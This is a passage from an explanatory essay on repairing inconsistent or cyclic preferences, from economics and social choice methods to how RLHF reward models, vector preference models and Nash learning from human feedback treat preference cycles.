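The resulting relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked A over B, B over C and C over A. The person has to choose something from a menu of all three, but the relation implies that she never chooses B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available. Whatever she chooses therefore contradicts one of the three rankings.

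Suppose Maya chooses as before between pairs of jobs, but picks B whenever A, B and C are all on offer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then drops A over B, because she has chosen B when A was available. B over C and C over A remain, so the cycle is gone and B is the only job that nothing beats. Roy's veto rule left the same two comparisons, but it dropped A over B because A scored low for interest. Bernheim and Rangel's rule uses Maya's choice from the larger menu as evidence about which comparison to drop, unlike methods that make the smallest possible edit to a person's preferences.

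The strength of that evidence depends on why Maya chose B. She may have thought harder with all three jobs in front of her, or her choice from the larger menu could be the mistake. Students in Butler and Pogrebna's study often reversed their preference between two gambles when they considered a third, and it isn't clear which of their answers was more accurate.

The rule is also sensitive to slips. If a person chooses job A over job B many times and B over A once, the rule ranks neither above the other. Butler and Pogrebna's students often gave a different answer when asked again, and the rule would leave every such pair unranked. It avoids cycles, but it could rank very few pairs when the record is long and noisy.

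Brandt and Harrenstein, in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, ask when a person's choices from different menus could come from preferences over whole sets of options. Roughly, their condition is that removing options she wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what she chooses. Maya would fail this test if she took only B from the three jobs, because removing C would make her switch to A. She could pass it if she regarded A, B and C as equally acceptable when all three were available, because removing any one of them would then remove an option she might have chosen.

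Bernheim and Rangel's rule is also of limited use to Maya because applying it requires knowing what she chooses when A, B and C are all available, which is the decision she is trying to make.

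## What does repairing inconsistent preferences do to them?

Repairing inconsistent preferences gives a person a single ranking to guide every later choice. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how the statistician Leonard Savage repaired his own. Savage faced a version of Allais's two choices with larger prizes:

- $500,000 for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
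- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second, which violates the independence axiom he defended. He then imagined deciding each prize by drawing one of 100 tickets, and set aside the 89 that pay the same whichever option he takes. In both choices, the other 11 either all pay $500,000, or ten pay $2,500,000 and one pays nothing. He found he would rather have the $500,000, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

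Savage's example is about the strongest case for repair, because he accepted the axiom, found a reason to give up one preference rather than the other, and made the change himself. Infante and colleagues also accept that households make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical energy. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes a hypothetical AI assistant whose user has cyclic preferences that predictably lose him money at the casino, though he otherwise cares about money. Sometimes nobody can ask the person, as when a doctor has to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about treatments conflict.

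In the first three cases, something besides the inconsistency suggests which preference to change. Most formal methods of repair have to manage without this.

### The fewest changes

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* draws each preference as an arrow from one option to another, and looks for the strict ranking that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows. Reversing a preference takes two changes. For Maya, the three rankings that tied on the swaps index tie again:

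| Repaired ranking | Preference reversed |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C over A |
| B, C, A, D | A over B |
| C, A, B, D | B over C |

Finding the smallest repair is equivalent to finding the smallest set of arrows whose deletion breaks every cycle, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback arc set. To see why, suppose a person has e arrows among n options and we delete f of them. A strict ranking has one arrow for every pair of options, or n(n − 1)/2 in all. We therefore have to add n(n − 1)/2 − (e − f) arrows, and the total number of changes is:

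f + n(n − 1)/2 − (e − f) = 2f + n(n − 1)/2 − e

Only f depends on how we repair the preferences, so the best repair deletes as few arrows as possible. Once no cycles are left, at least one strict ranking fits the remaining arrows.

A commenter on niplav's earlier draft suggested penalizing some changes more than others, for example by counting a deletion as 1.5 times as bad as an addition. Under the formula, the total would then be 2.5f plus a constant, so this particular penalty would make no difference. Penalties would have to differ between preferences, for example with a larger penalty for dropping the preference for A over B than for dropping the one for C over A.

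Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. If a person has a strict preference between every two options, the smallest repair is the ranking that reverses the fewest of those preferences. Finding that ranking is Slater's problem, which is known to be NP-hard, and any fast method for repairing preferences in general would also solve it. Maya's four options have only 24 rankings, so checking them all is easy, but ten options have about 3.6 million and twenty have more than two quintillion.

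### How often do repairs tie?

Niplav counted the smallest repairs for every possible pattern of arrows among up to five options, and for random samples with six and seven:

| Options | Average number of tied repairs | Patterns with a single best repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

The average roughly doubles with each added option, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit.

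Many of these ties come from gaps and indifference rather than cycles. In half of the patterns with two options, the person either has no preference or is indifferent, so both rankings are equally good repairs. With three options and a strict preference in every pair, there are eight patterns. Six are already rankings, and the other two are cycles with three equally good repairs each. The average number of best repairs is therefore 1.5 instead of 2.6, and 75% of patterns have a single best repair instead of 28%. The table thus overstates the problem of ties for someone with a strict preference in every pair.

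One drawback of the method is that it accepts only strict rankings. It therefore assigns a preference to someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee, and to someone who can't compare a career in law with one in philosophy. Yet Thornley and Petersen showed that a person who can't compare some options needn't lose anything as a result.

Niplav suggests treating each tied repair as one voter's ballot and combining them with a voting rule. This doesn't help Maya. Two of her three repaired rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting brings back the original cycle. The Borda count, which gives points according to place in each ranking, leaves A, B and C tied.

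### Scores and a cyclic remainder

HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues developed for combining the ratings of many people, avoids choosing between tied rankings. It gives each option a score, so that the differences between scores match the person's comparisons as closely as possible. Write Y(x, y) = 1 if she prefers x to y and −1 if she prefers y to x. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimize the sum, over all the pairs she has compared, of:

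(s(x) − s(y) − Y(x, y))²

If she has compared every pair, an option's score is its number of wins minus its number of losses, divided by the number of options. Jobs A, B and C each win two comparisons and lose one, so they score 0.25. Job D loses all three and scores −0.75. Subtracting the differences between scores from Maya's comparisons leaves a remainder:

| Comparison | Maya's preference | Difference in scores | Remainder |
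|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B or C over D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squares of her six comparisons add up to 6, and the squares of the remainder add up to 3, so half of the total is cyclic. The scores fit her three comparisons with D exactly but account for none of the other three.

HodgeRank also splits the remainder into two parts: the curl, which comes from inconsistencies among three options, and the harmonic part, which comes from longer cycles that can't be broken down into groups of three. Maya's remainder is all curl, while the remainder for the cycle of four flats, with no other comparisons, is all harmonic.

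The method is fast, because it only requires solving a set of linear equations, and it always gives a single result, even if some comparisons are missing. But as a repair, it replaces Maya's three strict preferences with ties she never expressed. Although the remainder records what the scores leave out, a system that stores only the scores will treat her as indifferent between A, B and C.

HodgeRank can also use the strength of each preference. Suppose Maya's preference for A over B counts double. The scores become 0.5 for A, 0.25 for C, 0 for B and −0.75 for D. The resulting ranking, A, C, B, D, contradicts two of her comparisons, although the ranking A, B, C, D would contradict only one. HodgeRank puts A first, whereas her maximal lottery with the same strengths made C the most likely choice.

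### What survives

Both methods keep D last for Maya. Niplav proves that if a person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, the smallest repair always keeps that group on top. HodgeRank did the same in every pattern niplav tested, including all patterns with up to five options, but niplav hasn't proved that it always does.

Smaller areas of consistency are less secure. Call a set of options a consistent part if the person ranks it strictly and completely, and adding any other option would spoil this. Maya has three such parts, each made up of D and two of the other jobs. Each of her smallest repairs keeps two of these parts and reverses a preference in the third. Averaged over all the patterns and tied repairs, niplav found that consistent parts survived at these rates:

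| Options | Fewest changes | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| 7 | 93.2% | 83.1% |

For HodgeRank, the rate falls to 70% with ten options. Even these figures overstate how much it preserves, because a tie counts as keeping a preference. When three options form a cycle, for example, HodgeRank declares them all equal, which counts as preserving everything. Niplav's patterns also include arrows from an option to itself, and such an option can't belong to a consistent part. This makes the consistent parts smaller and easier to keep under both methods.

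With four options, a preference can be lost in every smallest repair. Suppose someone prefers flat K to L, L to both M and N, and both M and N to K, and has never compared M with N. Deleting her preference for K over L breaks both cycles, while any other repair has to delete at least two preferences. Every smallest repair therefore puts L above K. That is good if K over L was a slip, but bad if it was the only comparison she had thought about carefully.

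To avoid such losses, any method must sometimes return a very large number of rankings. Suppose ten cycles of three options are stacked so that the person prefers everything in one cycle to everything in the cycles below it. Choosing one preference from each cycle gives a consistent part, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such parts. A ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Preserving every part at least once therefore requires at least 58 rankings, and this minimum grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

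These methods apply to definite options such as jobs, but niplav found no satisfactory way to repair preferences over gambles like Savage's. Arrows with a single weight can't represent someone who prefers x to y for certain but y to x when each is mixed with the same third prize. A representation that allows any preferences over gambles can describe such a person, but it may involve infinitely many comparisons, and niplav found no method for repairing them.

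### Repairing what a person said

People often express preferences as general statements rather than pair by pair. Suppose a diner says she prefers wine to beer, and later that she prefers beer to wine with meat. The first statement produces one arrow for fish and one for meat, and the second produces an arrow that contradicts the one for meat.

Deleting the first statement's arrow for meat breaks the cycle and leaves the diner preferring wine with fish and beer with meat. But no selection of her statements produces these preferences, because keeping the first statement would bring back the deleted arrow, and dropping it would also remove the arrow for fish. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, treat this as a reason not to repair arrows directly. They discard whole statements instead, with one of two goals: discarding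 the fewest statements or losing the fewest arrows. Both problems are NP-complete, meaning they are NP-hard but a proposed answer is easy to check.

In this example, though, the supposedly invalid repair seems the most sensible. The diner probably meant her second statement as an exception to the first. Discarding either statement satisfies the first goal, but the second goal requires discarding the exception, which produces only one arrow. She would then get wine with everything. Rauer and colleagues plan to study repairs that alter statements instead of removing them, which would allow the second statement to be read as an exception.

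Their experiments combined randomly generated statements from three simulated people, but the mathematics is the same for one person with conflicting statements. In one of the largest tests, with 468 statements about nine features, the results were:

| Goal | Statements discarded | Arrows lost (of 4,024) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest statements | 158 | 1,870 |
| Fewest arrows | 256 | 1,720 |

Even the smallest repair discarded a third of the statements and lost almost half the arrows. The losses were this large because the three simulated people often disagreed, and a single person would presumably have fewer conflicts. NP-hard problems like this one can be manageable in practice, since each of these repairs took less than 90 seconds. Deleting arrows directly took more than 10,000 seconds for a problem of the same size, partly because one contradictory pair of statements can produce many similar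 cycles.

### When the new preference wins

Sometimes one preference has priority because it is newer. *Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, describes Alice, who ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. After learning that bananas are much healthier than apples, she comes to prefer them. She has to drop her old preference for apples over bananas, but it would still follow by transitivity from her other preferences. So for each fruit in between, she also has to drop either the preference for apples over that fruit or the preference for that fruit over bananas.

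Removing a single preference in this way takes time proportional to the number of options, though removing several at once is NP-hard. The smallest change also isn't unique. If Alice drops her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, bananas move to the top of her ranking. If she drops her preferences for apples over pears and oranges, apples move to the bottom. Each repair gives up three preferences, so counting them can't show whether Alice got good news about bananas or bad news about apples.

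Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, propose axioms for such revisions. Among other things, the person must accept the new preference if it is consistent and keep all her old preferences if nothing conflicts, and the result must not depend on how she words her preferences.

Suppose Maya had first ranked the jobs A, B, C, D, and then decided that she prefers C to A. The nearest rankings that respect her decision are C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D, which each reverse two of her original comparisons. C, B, A, D reverses three, because it gives up both A over B and B over C when she could have kept one. But no list of comparisons fits the two nearest rankings and excludes the third, because the two agree only that C is above A and that D is last, which is also true of the third. Haret and Wallner prove that every measure of distance meeting four mild conditions has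 this problem. A system that revises preferences by choosing the nearest rankings must therefore be able to store several alternatives.

To get a single ranking, the method uses an ordering of the person's comparisons by how strongly she holds them. It starts with the new preference and every old one that isn't part of a conflict. It then goes through the comparisons between neighbors in the old ranking, from strongest to weakest, and adds each one unless it would complete a cycle. If Maya holds A over B more strongly than B over C, she ends with C, A, B, D. If B over C is stronger, she ends with B, C, A, D.

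Haret and Wallner prove that a revision method that always returns a single ranking satisfies their four axioms for such methods exactly when it works this way. The theorem shows that choosing between the two repairs amounts to treating one comparison as stronger, but not which one Maya holds more strongly. It also doesn't apply to her original cycle, in which no preference came last or had priority.

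### Preferences about preferences

Haret and Wallner take up the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people should resolve conflicts between their preferences by using preferences about those preferences. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong made this idea central to a research agenda he published in 2019. He proposed building a person's utility function from partial preferences, which compare imagined situations that differ in only a few respects. Partial preferences can conflict, so the person's preferences about them, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, help determine how much weight each one gets and how the method combines them. If a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes, that wish would reduce the weight given to her craving.

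Suppose Maya doesn't want to be someone who chooses a job for the money. Her preferences for A over B and for B over C both depend on pay, while her preference for C over A depends on interest and free time. If pay gets less weight, the best repairs drop one of the first two preferences, which gives the rankings B, C, A, D and C, A, B, D. Her higher-order preference rules out putting A first, but she still has to choose between B and C. Armstrong aimed for a utility function good enough to avoid disastrous results, and did not expect the method to find a uniquely correct one.

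In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something more ambitious, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would act for humanity as a whole, guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would start by extrapolating individuals' wishes. Yudkowsky recognized that a person's extrapolated wishes might still contradict each other, and called this muddle. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly and weren't muddled. The proposal would therefore repair conflicts that come from ignorance or hasty thinking, without requiring a complete ranking of everything else.

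Higher-order preferences justify repair better than counting arrows does, because the reason for giving up a preference comes from the person. But they can conflict too. The smoker may wish to be free of her craving and also to be someone who doesn't worry so much about her health. A still higher preference can resolve that conflict only if she has one.

### Is there a coherent self to recover?

Many economists who study mistakes in decision-making think that people have latent preferences, which they would reveal in their choices if they had enough attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this view treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no evidence that such an agent exists. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students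 who had been given the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. The difference seems irrational, but nothing shows which valuation is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues develop the argument with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but no limits on attention, memory, intelligence or self-control. If the SuperReasoner considers everything and finds neither option better overall, no rule of good reasoning forbids him from taking the one displayed more prominently. If rationality required him to rank them anyway, he might have to invent a preference, which no repair could recover because Joe didn't already have it.

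The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify the better choice without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sugary food, health apparently matters more to him than the pleasure of the cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Asking him which setting shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

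If Infante and colleagues are right about Joe, methods that rely on higher-order preferences have the same problem. But Joe is an invented example, and he doesn't show how often people's considered views of themselves change with their surroundings. A smoker who says she wants to quit, both when she is craving a cigarette and when she isn't, gives much better grounds for repair than Joe does.

Defenders of repair can also define a person's repaired preferences as those of the nearest coherent version of that person, without assuming that the actual person has these preferences latently. This avoids positing an inner agent, but several coherent versions may be equally near, as in Maya's case. Other evidence about what is good for people could break some ties. For example, health is usually good for people, which favors fruit for Joe, but no comparable general fact determines whether Maya should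 prefer pay, interest or free time.

Savage's repair looks less decisive in this light. He resolved the conflict by considering a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and trusting his preference there. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but deny that it was the only correct way to reflect on the problem. They think it shows at most that someone who accepts the axioms can settle on preferences to live with, not that other people who make Allais's choices have the same coherent preferences underneath.

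Infante and colleagues don't object to repairing preferences if no one claims that the result is what the person really wants. They call this regularising the data. Economists who model where unemployed people live have to give each person one home, though some have two and others have none. Similarly, a doctor might fit an unconscious patient's conflicting earlier answers to a coherent model in order to choose a treatment. The rankings that niplav's methods produce can also be useful in this way. An adviser could use A, B, C, D as a working summary of Maya's preferences, but B, C, A, D and C, A, B, D would fit them equally well.

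## What goes wrong when preference learning assumes coherence?

When developers train an AI system on people's judgments, they usually make those judgments consistent, often without meaning to. The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single number, and then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. Because one number per answer always yields a ranking, the reward model removes any cycle in the choices.

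Most of this research uses choices pooled from many people. The same mathematics applies to a system that learns from one person, such as Maya, but a cycle can mean something different there, because a group can produce a cycle even if each member has a consistent ranking.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option x has a score r(x), and the chance of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between their scores:

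P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose score is 1.39 higher has an 80% chance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the usual way to fit the model, which is to find the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Besides transitivity, the formula requires the odds of choosing A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose someone ranks A first, B second and C third, and picks the higher-ranked option 80% of the time in every pair, which is odds of 4 to 1. Given her odds for A over B and B over C, the formula would require odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or about 94%. The best fit to all her choices gets the ranking right, but it predicts about 73% for A over B and for B over C, and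 87% for A over C, instead of 80% for each.

### Maya's cycle becomes a tie

Now suppose a system asks Maya about each pair of jobs A, B and C equally often, and she picks the job she prefers 80% of the time. Her odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are each 4 to 1, so their product is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but the model requires it to be 1.

The best fit gives all three jobs the same score. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would make the data more probable. Job A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 20% of those with C, so it wins half overall, and so do B and C. Only equal scores predict these totals. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, so Maya's firm opinions look like indifference. If she also picks each of these jobs over D 80% of the time, the model scores D 1.39 points lower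 and predicts those comparisons perfectly. HodgeRank gave a similar result, but it also returned the cyclic remainder, which a reward model discards.

More data doesn't help. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model that is closest, on average over the pairs in the data, to the real choice probabilities. For Maya that model is the tie, so a million answers would only narrow the uncertainty around 50%.

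The average also depends on which questions the system asks. If it asks about A and B twice as often as about the other two pairs, the best fit ranks the jobs A, C, B. This ranking contradicts two of Maya's three preferences and results entirely from how often the system asks about each pair. If the system never asks about A and C, the model fits her answers perfectly and predicts that she will choose A over C 94% of the time. She actually chooses C 80% of the time, but the system could not detect this error from its data.

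Developers then train the language model to favor answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If A, B and C have equal scores, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. An assistant that recommended A nine times as often as C before training would still do so afterward, although Maya prefers C. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and leads to the same result.

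### Contexts the system doesn't see

When the comparisons come from many people, fitting scores to match each option's total wins amounts to a voting rule. If people compare every pair equally often, the option with the most wins gets the highest score, as in a Borda count election. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for what they call hidden context, anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the data, such as who is judging.

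Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order P, Q, R and 40 rank them Q, R, P. A majority prefers P to each of the other answers. But P wins 60% of its comparisons while Q wins 70%, because everyone prefers Q to R. The reward model therefore gives Q the highest score. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the developers probably didn't realize they were choosing a voting rule.

Hidden context can also affect a single person's preferences. The advisor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example has a different favorite meeting place each day. A system that isn't given the day scores all three places equally, though it could pick the right one every time if it had that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single score, since developers can take a wide range as a sign that something is missing. This would help the advisor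 more than Maya, whose reasons for her cycle are the same every day.

Pairwise choices may not show why a set of preferences is inconsistent. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying the different types of people in a mixed crowd requires rankings of three or more answers. The same problem arose with Tversky's students, whose pairwise choices could have come from cyclic preferences or from a ranking that changed.

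### Separating wants from mistakes

A system that allows for mistakes has to infer both what a person wants and how she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call these the reward function and the planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and prove that observing a person's behavior isn't enough to determine either one. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward function. If Maya takes job B, she may want it and be choosing well, or want to avoid it and be choosing badly. Further observation wouldn't help, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

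Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
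- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always fails.

A realistic account of someone's values and biases takes longer to describe. It also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Even so, the argument poses a serious problem for learning values from observation alone.

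Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's values or planning that can't come from observation alone. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model also makes such an assumption, that a person most wants what she chooses most often and that her other choices are noise. A system could instead ask Maya which choices she regrets. Her answer seems like better evidence, but using it requires assuming that she means what she says.

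Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show what a system can learn about someone's preferences if it assumes the right bias. They simulate people walking across a small map to find somewhere to eat. Like the apple-eater, these people discount the future hyperbolically. Alice heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and gives in to temptation. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route.

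Their program works backward from the walks. It calculates the probability of each of many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness. In one test, given someone who ended up at the donut shop twice and the café once, it assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. In a separate experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café, then rated explanations of walks like Alice's and Beth's. They rated explanations that mentioned temptation highest.

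A probability of 59% is only slightly better than a coin toss, though it rises if the program assumes that people act less randomly. Not knowing what a person believes adds ambiguity. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed and the program has no information about whether she knows, her detour could also mean that she wanted noodles.

Evans and colleagues still assume that each person has a coherent utility function behind the temptation, so Infante and colleagues' objection to an inner rational agent applies here too. If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, the program will still look for one. It would also wrongly attribute Maya's cycle to randomness, because impatience can't explain it and the program has no other explanation available.

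### Learning from clicks

Many companies infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict her behavior well and still fail to identify what she values.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have studied this problem mathematically for one user of an online platform. In their model, the user has an impulsive side, which can keep her scrolling, and a considered side, which cares whether the time was worth it. A platform that increases the time she spends there can make her worse off, yet it would conclude from its own data that it had succeeded.

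In an audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found evidence of such a conflict across a group of users. They asked the users to rate posts picked by the site's engagement-based algorithm and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm showed them more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. They did slightly prefer its selection overall, so their clicks were some evidence of what they wanted. But a system that learns only from clicks can't identify which ones the user would endorse.

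### Options as vectors

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that most theoretical work on the subject uses models that impose transitivity, even though preferences can form cycles. One alternative is a model that takes two answers as input and predicts which one people will prefer. It can represent any cycle, but it has to evaluate every pair separately, and its prediction can change with the order of the answers.

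Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which needs to process each answer only once. It gives each option a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each option has two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow from the center of a plane. The score for preferring x to y is:

s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

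The model turns this score into a probability with the same formula as Bradley–Terry, using s(x, y) in place of r(x) − r(y). Swapping the options changes the sign of the score, as in Fishburn's theory, so the chances of choosing x and choosing y add up to 100%. The score is the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from x to y. Option x is therefore more likely to be chosen than y if y lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from x.

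This model fits Maya's cycle exactly. If the arrows for A, B and C have a length of 1.265 and point at 0°, 120° and 240°, each job beats the next with a score of 1.265² × sin 120° = 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80%.

But there is nowhere to put D. A, B and C can all beat D only if they all lie within half a turn clockwise from D. Arrows within the same half-turn can't form a cycle, because the one furthest clockwise beats the others. So two dimensions can represent either Maya's cycle or D being worse than the other jobs, but not both. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for an option that beats everything in a cycle.

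With four dimensions, the model can add the scores from a second plane to those from the first. D has no arrow in the first plane. In the second plane, A, B and C share one arrow, and D's arrow is a quarter-turn counterclockwise from it. The first plane determines the cycle, and the second determines the comparisons with D.

Huang and colleagues prefer to add an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + (score from the vectors)

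In Maya's case, options A, B and C can all have the same ordinary score, 1.39 above D's, while the vectors represent the cycle. Huang and colleagues also state that for any fixed number of dimensions, vectors alone will fail for some cycles. In their proof, they fix the vectors for the cycle before trying to add another option. This shows that a particular arrangement of vectors can make it impossible to add the new option, but not that every arrangement would.

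### How much do these models help?

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they constructed from a data set that rates answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. The Bradley–Terry model's best results were close to the 67% limit for any ranking, which can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The test confirms that Zhang and colleagues' model can learn a cycle, but it doesn't show that cycles are common in people's judgments, because these cycles were constructed.

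Both teams also trained reward models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons, using two small language models from 2024. They then tested how often each reward model picked the better answer. The table gives the percentage correct for the best version of each:

| Test and language model | Bradley–Terry | Vectors | Score plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | not tested |
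| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | not tested |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who didn't test the combined model, and the last two from Huang and colleagues. The gains are small except in the first row. The correct answers in these tests never form a cycle, so even that gain may have come from the vector model's greater flexibility rather than its ability to represent cycles.

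Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to train language models, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the language models' answers against its own. Models trained with vectors won more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers, which AI judges tend to favor. After a correction for length, the Bradley–Terry versions did better in 10 of the 12.

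Huang and colleagues' combined model had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry. They also changed the training method, giving the ordinary score more weight at first and the vectors more weight later, so the difference isn't due to the reward model alone.

### Training for an answer that nothing beats

A model that represents Maya's cycle doesn't determine what to recommend, since each of A, B and C loses to another job. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest looking for a policy, a rule for answering that can include chance, that does at least as well as any other. They define it through a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins if people prefer its answer:

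π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

When both players use this policy, neither can do better by being the only one to switch, so the game is at a Nash equilibrium. For Maya, the equilibrium is her maximal lottery, with equal chances of A, B and C.

In practice, Munos and colleagues also penalize each player for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is small, an assistant that usually recommends A will move toward an even mix, because a policy that recommends C more often would beat it. A Bradley–Terry reward model would not push it to change.

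Munos and colleagues designed the method to combine many people's preferences, and they defined a preference as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. In one of their examples, there are three groups of people. The first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs, so the average preferences form a cycle even though no individual's do.

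Suppose the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the crowd. Answer 1 then has the highest reward, and a system that simply maximizes reward will always give it. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the system will always give answer 2 instead. The Nash equilibrium changes much less:

| Shares of the three groups | Answer with the highest reward | Nash equilibrium (answers 1, 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
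| 32%, 34%, 34% | 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | 2 | 32%, 32%, 36% |

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the crowd's diversity. This argument doesn't apply to Maya, because she is one person choosing one job, not a group in which each recommendation could satisfy a third of the members.

A model that trains only against itself may keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. Munos and colleagues train the model against a blend of its current and original versions. They prove that, for a fixed list of possible answers, the model approaches the equilibrium of the game with penalties at a rate proportional to 1/T after T steps. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) develops another algorithm for the same kind of game, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate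 images.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarizing text, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best version beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. But the results depended heavily on the training opponent, and the version that trained only against the original model won just 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that their method is superior, and that a fair comparison would require a larger study.

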